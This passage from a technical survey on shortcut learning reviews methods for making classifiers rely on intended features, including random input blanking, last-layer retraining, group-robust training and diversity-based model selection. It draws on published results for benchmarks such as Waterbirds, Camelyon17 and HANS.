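| Choose the option that shares most words with the text | 90% |
| Look in the sentence most similar to the question | almost no share was enough |
| Pick the only name, date or place of the right type | almost no share was enough |

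These shares are not as bad as they look, because with four options a useless rule is still right a quarter of the time. Word overlap therefore carries no information once it fails on 75% of examples. The remaining difference may not come from reliance at all, since a text with several names of the right type is harder, and even a perfect reader might score lower on it. Equal scores are therefore too strict a target, and accuracy on the conflicting examples is a better one.

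It is also unclear whether an easily learned shortcut needs more exceptions or fewer. Shinoda and colleagues found that the shortcuts their models learned most readily needed the smallest share of exceptions. They cite an earlier study of grammatical tasks in which Lovering and colleagues found the opposite, but Lovering and colleagues measured how many exceptions a model needed to reach a low error on the exceptions themselves.

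Designers can edit existing images instead of collecting new ones. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then pasted watermarks onto random training images and retrained the last layer. This reduced the drop in accuracy from watermarks from 25.4 points to 5.8 and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. The designer has to know what the shortcut is, but not which images contain it.

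Conflicting examples make a network rely on the intended feature, but they don't teach it to use the shortcut as well. If the shortcut is wrong so often that it carries no information about the label, using it does not reduce the training loss, and the network will fail when the intended feature is unreadable.

### Blanking channels at random

To prepare a network for a missing channel, the designer can blank channels at random during training. Suppose that each of two channels is blank 30% of the time, independently of the other. Both are present in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, exactly one in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and neither in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. For stars and moons with separate channels, training then minimises

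0.49·L(both) + 0.21·L(shape only) + 0.21·L(position only) + 0.09·L(neither),

where each L is the average loss on inputs of that kind. This counteracts the shrinking training signal behind gradient starvation. A network that uses only position has a margin near zero when position is blank, so these examples pull on the weights at about half of full strength, however confident the network is about the others.

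The network can learn only class frequencies from the 9% of examples with both channels blanked. Designers can avoid such examples by blanking at most one channel at a time, instead of blanking each channel independently.

*Knockout* gives the method a statistical justification. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training with random blanking estimates several distributions in one model:

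- P(label | all inputs) when nothing is blank
- P(label | the inputs that remain) for every combination of blank inputs that occurs in training
- P(label) when everything is blank

Blanking must not depend on the inputs or the label. If the designer blanked a sensor more often for faulty machines, the blank would predict a fault and become a new shortcut. The network must also be able to tell a blank from a real value. *Knockout* recommends −1 for a number scaled between 0 and 1, an extra category for a categorical input, and 10 or −10 for an unbounded standardised number. For whole images, such extreme values can make training unstable, so the paper recommends an image of zeros or the mean image, which real images almost never match.

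Blanking usually helps, but not always. One test in *Knockout* was to detect prostate cancer from three kinds of magnetic resonance image. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Images available at test time | Ordinary training | Training with random blanking |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| T2-weighted only | 0.432 | 0.639 |
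| Diffusion-weighted only | 0.616 | 0.628 |
| Diffusion coefficient only | 0.687 | 0.601 |

Blanking during training should match the way inputs are expected to go missing. In a task that combined street and aerial photographs of trees, blanking all the features from one view together gave an F1 score of 0.417 when only the street view was available. Blanking features individually gave 0.381, and ordinary training gave 0.357. *Knockout* does not compare the method with training a separate network for each combination of inputs, which might do better if only a few combinations can occur.

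Blanking does not protect against a misleading channel. Whenever both channels are present in training, they agree, so the loss does not measure what the network does when they conflict. In the earlier worked example, the network with logit 3*s* + *p* is right on every input when either feature is set to zero, but it follows *s* whenever the two conflict. Blanking may bring the two weights closer together, but if they were equal, the logit would be zero whenever the features conflict.

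A network trained this way can at least help detect a conflict. An engineer can run it twice on the same input, blanking a different channel each time. If both features were fully predictive in training, the two answers should almost always agree. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the data have changed, but it does not show which channel is wrong.

### Testing whether the neglected feature survives

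If a network contains a feature that its last layer ignores, the designer can keep the rest of the network and replace only that layer. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence of such a feature using the Waterbirds photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network could therefore recognise the birds, but a mismatched background often changed its prediction.

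Their remedy, called deep feature reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Assemble a smaller set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. Keep every example of the rarest combination and a random sample of the others.
3. Pass these examples through the network and save the numbers that enter its last layer.
4. Discard the last layer and fit a logistic regression to the saved numbers, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. Use half of the set to choose the strength of the penalty.
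5. Repeat the fit ten times with different balanced samples and average the weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on two image and two text datasets. Average accuracy in the table is accuracy on data with the original mix of groups.

| Task and shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
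| Blond hair in celebrity photographs; gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other; words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments; mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The balanced set should consist of new examples if possible. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training images, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% for birds and 80.7% for hair colour.

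The method also worked on coloured digits when the training set contained no exceptions, although the balanced set did contain some. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 77.3%. This does not prove that the first round of training taught the network the digits' shapes, because Hermann and Lampinen showed that even random networks carry much information about their inputs.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control experiment on stacked images. The upper half showed a 0 or a 1, which always matched the label in training, and the lower half showed something harder to recognise. They trained a second network on the upper half alone, so it could not have learned anything about the lower half, and then retrained its last layer on complete images.

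| Lower half | Accuracy of the control network |
|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 9 | 92.5% |
| Coats and dresses | 92.1% |
| Cars and trucks | 61.4% |

A network trained on the complete images clearly beat the control only for the digits 7 and 9, where it scored 99%. For clothes and vehicles it did about as well as the control, so this test gives no evidence that the network had learned those features from the training set. When 1% or 5% of the training images were exceptions, retraining beat the control in all three tasks. Deep feature reweighting is therefore much more dependable when the original data contain some exceptions.

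Pretraining also matters. Without ImageNet weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset only from 6.9% to 53.9%. That dataset has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn good features from scratch. On a dataset of over 160,000 celebrity photographs, the same method reached 85.0% without ImageNet weights.

### When retraining the last layer is not enough

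The last layer can change how much weight it gives each unit below it, but it cannot separate two features that the same unit responds to. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert looked for such units in a network that classified skin lesions (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To build a balanced set of 240 images, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 images of malignant lesions.

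| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, but some of the remaining units responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. The evidence for this is heat maps of a few images, and heat maps can be inaccurate. The retrained network was also more accurate with a patch than without one in both classes, which suggests that it still used the patch. It may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut created by the retraining.

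In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much of the damage from shortcuts lies below the last layer. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks, with the final layer as the last block. They then trained some blocks on skewed data, where a shortcut almost always matched the label, and the others on clean data, where it did not. All blocks trained simultaneously and for the same length of time.

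When the final layer was trained on clean data and the layers below it on skewed data, 12% to 33% of the added error remained in networks that started from ImageNet weights, and about 38% remained in one that started from random weights. The last column below applies these percentages to the error rates.

| Data and network | Error, all clean | Error, all skewed | Error with only the last layer clean |
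|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with a digit as a watermark, VGG-11 | 7.2% | 52.4% | about 18% |
| Birds on matching backgrounds, ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | about 7% |
| Hair colour linked to gender, ConvNeXt-T | 5.8% | 20.8% | about 8% |
| Birds on matching backgrounds, VGG-11 without earlier training | 4.9% | 35.2% | about 16% |

The reverse arrangement was much safer. When the lower blocks learned from clean data and only the last layer from skewed data, networks that started from ImageNet weights kept less than 1% of the added error for the watermarks and the birds, and at most 18% for hair colour. A large clean dataset is therefore better used to train the lower blocks than the last layer. However, this arrangement is less accurate when the shortcut holds. On test images whose watermark always matched the class, a small vision transformer with lower blocks trained on clean data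 had an error of 3.4%, compared with 0.3% for one trained entirely on skewed data.

No single layer contains the shortcut. In general, the earlier blocks made the shortcut easy to use and the later ones lost the intended feature, but the exact blocks varied. In the networks that started from ImageNet weights, two early blocks of the vision transformer accounted for 80% of the effect of making watermarks easy to use, while for gender in the celebrity photographs, the block just below the final layer accounted for about 60% of that effect in all four architectures. There is therefore no fixed set of layers to retrain.

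Retraining more layers also takes more data than a small balanced set provides. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on their balanced set of bird images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. With a large set, training the whole network works better. Retraining the last layer on ImageNet photographs repainted to remove their natural texture raised the share of answers based on shape, in tests where shape and texture conflict, from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those photographs raised it to 81%.

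### Changing what training minimises

Another approach changes the objective. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group-robust training minimises the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

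min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from group g,

where θ stands for the network's weights. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and another 5%. Model A has a loss of 0.1 in the large group and 2.0 in the small one, and model B has 0.3 and 0.4. Ordinary training prefers A, whose average loss is 0.195 compared with 0.305 for B. Group-robust training prefers B, because its worst loss is 0.4 and not 2.0.

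The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for inputs after deployment. It also needs examples in each group. If two features are both fully predictive, the groups where they conflict have no examples, so the method cannot distinguish between the rules that fit the data.

A similar problem arises when a large network memorises its training set. Its training loss is close to zero in every group, so the worst group's loss is about the same as the average. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method worked only if they stopped the network from fitting the data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early.

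| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary objective | Group-robust objective |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair colour, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The settings that make group-robust training work make ordinary training worse for the rarest group, because a network that cannot fit every training example fails to fit the few that contribute least to the average loss. Once tuned, group-robust training and last-layer retraining perform about equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the two methods' worst-group accuracies differed by at most three percentage points on all four datasets they compared. Last-layer retraining takes less compute and needs group labels only for the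 small balanced set.

Spectral decoupling needs no group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for gradient starvation. It adds a penalty on the size of the logit *f*(*x*) to the usual loss:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (λ/2)·f(x)²,

where *m* is the margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An example's pull on the weights is now 1/(1 + exp(*m*)) − λ*m*, which reaches zero at a finite margin. For λ = 0.1 this margin is about 1.6. Strengthening the dominant feature beyond that point increases the loss, so the network can gain by using a weaker feature to even out the margins of different examples.

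The penalty can work only if the features vary separately from one example to the next. In the earlier linear model with features of strengths 3 and 1, every example pushes the weights in the same direction. The penalty reduces how far the weights move but doesn't change their direction, so the contributions stay at 9 to 1. Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts stay influential even under a strong penalty on large outputs, which is another reason for caution.

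Recent tests give little support for a general-purpose change to training. None of the changes that Oh and colleagues tried on infrared images of tumours in 2026 helped much. Tsoy and Konstantinov changed the learning rate or weight decay in one or two blocks of a network at a time, or froze all blocks but one. Measuring where the shortcut lay helped predict which learning-rate changes and which choices of frozen blocks would work, but not which weight-decay changes would. They conclude that such remedies have to fit the dataset and the architecture.

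### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. To study this, Li and colleagues built a dataset of car images in which the task was to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also had a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each matched the car in 95% of images, independently of each other, so both failed to match in only 0.25%.

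The table gives accuracy on data with the original mix, then the percentage points lost when one or both shortcuts indicated the wrong label.

| Training method | Original mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust, both shortcuts labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group-robust, only background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
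| Group-robust, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last layer retrained, both labelled | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last layer retrained, only background labelled | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Edited images, a separate last layer for each kind of edit | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When group-robust training used labels only for the background, the performance loss from a misleading object more than doubled. The network probably relied more on the object because it was the next easy way to fit the class labels. Testing only the background would have made the method look successful.

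Some methods try to guess the group labels. They train a first network briefly, treat its errors as exceptions to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight when training a second network. This fails if the first network learns different shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the car data, the first network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of balanced images and the object on 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. One such method, JTT, therefore increased the accuracy lost to a wrong object when the first network trained for one pass, and the accuracy lost to a wrong background when it trained for two.

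Li and colleagues' method gave the best result in the table. They edited the images to vary each known shortcut and trained a separate last layer on each kind of edit. Another layer estimated which kind of edit a new image most resembled and weighted the outputs accordingly. This avoids conflicts between edits, such as the one on ImageNet, where repainting the images to weaken texture had made networks depend more on the carton watermark. The designer must still know every type of shortcut in advance. Spectral decoupling doesn't require this, and it roughly halved the loss when both shortcuts were wrong, but it left the reliance on the background almost unchanged. On ImageNet, where only the last layer was trained, it had no clear benefit for any shortcut.

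### Lost accuracy and borrowed test data

Most of these remedies lower accuracy on data that resemble the training set. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut will mislead. Le and colleagues also repeated last-layer retraining on the bird photographs. If both types of bird are equally common, their results give the following averages:

| | Background matches the bird | Background conflicts |
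|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.0% | 79.7% |
| Retrained last layer | 95.3% | 91.9% |

Retraining lowers accuracy by 2.7 points on images with a matching background and raises it by about 12.3 points on images with a conflicting one. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the images in use have a conflicting background. At the training set's 5%, the ordinary network is about two points more accurate. The designer may still prefer the retrained network if errors on the rare conflicting images are more serious.

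Published gains also tend to be larger than a designer should expect, because researchers usually tune their methods on examples of the same shift they test. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that researchers use group-labeled data to choose the settings for nearly all methods in this field, even methods that don't need those labels for training. The choice of settings can matter as much as the method. Across six combinations of learning rate, weight decay and image cropping, the worst-group accuracy of their ordinary bird classifier ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while its average accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. A designer without any conflicting examples could not have told which combination was best.

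If a designer does have conflicting examples, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using some of them for training, not just for tuning. After last-layer retraining, the same six networks all had a worst-group accuracy of at least 88%. The final test needs conflicting examples that were not used in training or tuning, preferably from another source. Le and colleagues could have checked whether their network had merely learned to recognise pasted patches by testing it on malignant lesions with real ones.

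### Checking the remedy with reliance tests

After applying the remedy, the designer repeats the earlier reliance tests and compares the results with the aim, because higher worst-group accuracy does not show how the network now combines its features.

| Test | Network meant to ignore the shortcut | Network meant to work with either feature |
|---|---|---|
| Features in conflict | follows the intended feature | may follow either, so the designer must measure it |
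| Shortcut shuffled | accuracy and logits hardly change | logits change, and accuracy may fall |
| Shortcut blank | accuracy hardly changes | as accurate as a network trained on the intended feature alone |
| Intended feature blank | accuracy falls to chance | as accurate as a network trained on the shortcut alone |

A designer who trains a network with random blanking should test it on the values a broken sensor would actually produce, because a network that has learned to treat −1 as missing may treat a sensor stuck at 0 as a genuine measurement. The designer should also test what happens when each of the other features that predict the label is wrong, including those the remedy did not target, and when several are wrong together. In the car data, accuracy after ordinary training fell by 15 points when the background was wrong and 11 when the object was wrong, but by 69 when both were,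 so testing one feature at a time would have missed the largest drop.

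## How to choose between models with the same held-out accuracy

To choose between models with the same held-out accuracy, a designer needs a test on which the models behave differently. The designer also needs models that use different features, and ordinary retraining often fails to produce such models.

### Same score, different behaviour

In their 2020 experiments, D'Amour and colleagues compared models that differed in little more than the random seed.

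Fifty ResNet-50 networks were trained on ImageNet, then tested on artificially damaged copies of the test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
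| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger model pretrained on far more images was more accurate on every test, but the accuracy of 30 fine-tuned copies of it still had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points on images with changed contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

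Ten networks that diagnosed diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning. Their AUC varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Small samples give more variable scores, and the new camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation remained significant in a test that allowed for sample size (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks also gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the new one.

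**Language.** The researchers pretrained BERT with five random seeds and fine-tuned each copy with 20 more to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on HANS, a test where shortcuts such as counting shared words fail. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07, so picking the model with the best standard score would hardly have improved performance on HANS. Both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds affected the results, and models that shared a pretrained copy tended to behave alike on many of the stress tests.

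### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types of stress test.

| Type | Procedure | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Divide a labelled test set by some attribute and compare accuracy between the parts | The model may work worse for some groups, and the test set has enough examples of each |
| Shifted | Measure average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way | The designer knows what will change, such as the camera or the hospital |
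| Contrastive | Change one thing in each input and compare the outputs before and after | The designer suspects a particular feature and can edit it |

Testing subgroups separately can reveal differences between models with the same average accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition classifiers separately for each skin type. For one type, with 798 images, the classifiers' accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). For three others, chance could account for the variation. But when two features both predict every label in an ordinary test set, splitting the set cannot reveal which one a model uses, because the features never conflict.

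A test on shifted data directly estimates a model's accuracy in deployment, provided that the test data resemble the data the model will receive there. It gives little information about the cause of any drop in accuracy.

Contrastive tests give more detail about the cause, and they need no labels if the edit to the input shouldn't change the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues used models to rate how similar a sentence about a doctor was to the same sentence about a woman and about a man, and did the same for many other professions. The correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 100 models with nearly equal scores on the main task. Swapping one channel of an input to create a conflict is also a contrastive test.

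Another experiment shows that an average can hide differences between models. Two networks that predicted kidney injury in hospital patients differed only in their random seed. Shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant changed some of each network's decisions, but mostly for different patients.

A model that passes one stress test may fail another. Among the 100 language models, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so the designer should choose tests that match the changes expected in use.

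### Training models to disagree

Stress tests can only help if at least one candidate uses the intended feature, and retrained networks may all use the shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) showed this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. They trained two networks independently and used a few labels to pick the better one, which had a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%. When they trained two classifiers to differ and chose between them in the same way, the chosen classifier's worst-group accuracy was 82.4%.

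Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head must fit the training labels, but the heads must also give statistically independent answers on unlabelled data from the place of use, called target data. Training minimises

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

CE is the cross-entropy of head *i* on the labelled training data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The last term keeps each head's class frequencies on the target data close to an expected distribution *p(y)*, so that a head cannot give every target input the same label.

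Mutual information is a better measure than a count of disagreements, because a head that reversed every answer of another would always disagree with it while using the same feature. The rules for stars and moons show a subtler problem. Suppose all four combinations of shape and position are equally common in the target data. All the rules below fit the training labels.

| Pair of rules | Inputs on which they disagree | Mutual information |
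|---|---|---|
| Shape and shape | 0% | 0.69 |
| Shape and "star only if both features point to it" | 25% | 0.22 |
| "Star only if both" and "star if either" | 50% | 0.08 |
| Shape and position | 50% | 0 |

Counting disagreements would not separate the last two pairs. Mutual information favours shape and position, but this depends on the mix of target data. If every target input were conflicting, the shape and position rules would always give opposite answers and their mutual information would be 0.69.

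DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the features sometimes conflict. In Lee and colleagues' tests with shortcuts that fully predicted the training labels, it did far better than methods that need labelled examples where the shortcut fails.

| Task, with a shortcut that always holds in training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group-robust training | Worst group, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
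| Type of bird; background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth; lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Relation between two sentences; words such as "never" | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The comparison favours DivDis, because the other two methods did not use the unlabelled target data. DivDis also gained less on some other tasks. For patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain, it raised the AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737. On celebrity photographs that did include exceptions, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% whether or not the researchers used group labels for tuning. JTT reached 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them.

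### Training a second model against the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train complete networks one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first network in the ordinary way. The second must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, each unlabelled input adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight α:

A = −log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)),

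where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to each class. If both give "star" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log(0.18), or 1.71. If the second gives "moon" 0.9 instead, the penalty is −log(0.82), or 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where two features are each fully predictive, the first model uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data cover the combinations missing from training. The second model then uses only the other feature. If the unlabelled inputs resemble the training data, however, the penalty conflicts with fitting the training labels.

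The unlabelled data can come from somewhere other than the setting where the model will be used. For digits stacked on vehicles, the researchers also tried unlabelled images that paired digits with frogs, cats and other subjects. The table gives the accuracy of whichever of two models had the higher validation accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT with unlabelled test images | D-BAT with other unlabelled images |
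|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, with unrelated digits | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicles, with unrelated digits | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The last row uses Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. The result for vehicles shows how much can depend on the choice of unlabelled images. A bad choice can create a new shortcut. If the second network can easily recognise the unlabelled images, it can use the same feature as the first and reverse its answer on those images.

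### Keeping models independent and realistic

DivDis and D-BAT compare the models' answers. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare what the models respond to. A model's input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises its logit fastest. The method penalises each pair of models by

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

which is 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. For stars and moons, the score 3*s* + *p* has the gradient (3, 1) and *s* + 3*p* has (1, 3), so the penalty is (6/10)² = 0.36. The pure shape and position rules have a penalty of 0.

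Two models having gradients at right angles does not guarantee that each model uses only one feature. The score 3*p* − *s* also fits the training data, and its gradient is at right angles to that of 3*s* + *p*, but it gives shape a negative weight. If position were missing, it would give the wrong answer every time.

In an image with thousands of pixels, models can also satisfy the penalty by relying on different isolated pixels, which is useless on natural images. A second penalty prevents this:

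‖proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖².

Here proj keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to realistic variation among images. To learn which variation is realistic, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad fit a simpler model to unlabelled images, ideally including images like those expected in use. They used either principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, or a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

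The method was tested on collages of four small pictures. Each picture fully predicted the label in training, but only one of the four matched the label in each test.

| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| Independence only, 128 models | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Independence and realism, 8 models, with fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
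| Trained on data like each test | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

During fine-tuning, each model trained on the pixels it responded to most, and random values from other images replaced the rest. Spectral decoupling found only the digit.

These figures apply only if someone has already picked the best model for each test. The same is true of the Camelyon17 result, where the method raised accuracy at the new hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. DivDis reached 90.4% on that dataset, but the two results can't be ranked fairly because Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained only a new classifier on top of one frozen network, so their models could use only features that the network already extracted.

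### Deciding between two models with a few labels

Suppose one model uses shape, another uses position, and they agree on every training example. When they disagree on a new input, exactly one of them is right, so a single correct label decides between them. In Lee and colleagues' test with digits and vehicles, one label was enough when they chose the input on which the two heads disagreed most, while labelling inputs at random took up to 32 labels.

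If some labels are wrong, the designer can label several conflicting inputs and keep the model that matches the majority. Let ε be the probability that a label is wrong, and suppose that the errors are independent. With an odd number *m* of labels, the probability of keeping the wrong model is

Σ C(m, k)·εᵏ·(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than m/2,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* labels out of *m*.

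| Wrong labels | Labels needed to be right 95% of the time | Labels needed to be right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 7 | 13 |
| 30% | 17 | 31 |

Lee and colleagues give a general formula for choosing among *N* models with a probability of error of at most δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best model and the next best. On conflicting inputs, the shape and position models differ by Δ = 1 − 2ε. With 20% wrong labels, Δ is 0.6, and the formula gives 25 labels for 95% certainty. The exact calculation gives 7. The formula is cautious, but it shows how quickly noise raises the cost. As ε approaches 50%, Δ approaches zero and the number of labels grows without limit.

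Labeling only the inputs on which the models disagree saves a lot of work when disagreements are rare. If the models disagree on 5% of inputs, a designer who labels at random needs about 140 labels to get 7 that help choose between them, because the models give the same answer on the other 133.

More labels do not help if the labelling errors share a cause. For example, if annotators judge a bird by its background, their labels will consistently favour the model that does the same. The designer should therefore have someone check these few labels carefully.

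The labelled inputs should also come from both empty cells of the table of stars and moons. A star in a moon corner with the label "star" rules out the position rule, but it fits both the shape rule and the rule "star if either shape or position indicates a star". A moon in a star corner distinguishes these two rules, because the shape rule gives "moon" and the other gives "star".

When no labels are available, a person can look at heat maps of the image regions that affect each model. In the test with digits and vehicles, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so a designer who knew the vehicle was the intended feature could immediately choose the second head. This works less well if the features share the same pixels.

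### Can held-out accuracy guide the choice?

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad argue that held-out accuracy is not a reliable way to select a model for changed data unless the designer makes further assumptions. This must be true when two features both fully predict the label, because a model can use either one and get the same held-out accuracy. Teney et al. also observed it on Camelyon17, where accuracy on the hospitals seen in training did not correlate with accuracy on either of two new hospitals.

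On other benchmarks, however, held-out accuracy often closely predicts accuracy on changed data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. They rescaled the accuracies with the probit function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and plotted accuracy on changed data against held-out accuracy. In many cases the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. R² below is the share of the variation that the line explains.

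| Change in the data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, newly collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

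In tests on small photographs, models trained for longer, with more data or with different settings all followed the same linear relationship between held-out accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy. For changes like these, improving held-out accuracy is a sensible way to improve accuracy in use.

This result is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, because a line through models of widely different accuracy helps in choosing between a weak model and a strong one but is of little use for choosing among 50 networks whose held-out accuracies differ by a tenth of a point. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, such as Camelyon17, where models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital.

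Mania and Sra have proposed an explanation for the linear trend between models' held-out accuracy and their accuracy under distribution shift. It assumes, among other things, that a less accurate model rarely gets an input right when a more accurate one gets it wrong. Models that use different features can violate this assumption, as a model that uses shape and one that uses position do on inputs where the two features indicate different labels.

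A model with higher held-out accuracy can be less accurate out of distribution. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at a hospital not in the training data. Classifiers trained to have different input gradients showed the pattern more clearly. The researchers also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

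They also showed how a study could miss this. When they plotted all ten networks together using only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line.

| Plot of accuracy on changed data against held-out accuracy | Likely cause | Use of held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | mild change | a good guide |
| Vertical line | underspecification | cannot separate the models |
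| No clear trend | underspecification in a harder task | a poor guide |
| Flat line at low accuracy | a change too severe for every model | no help |
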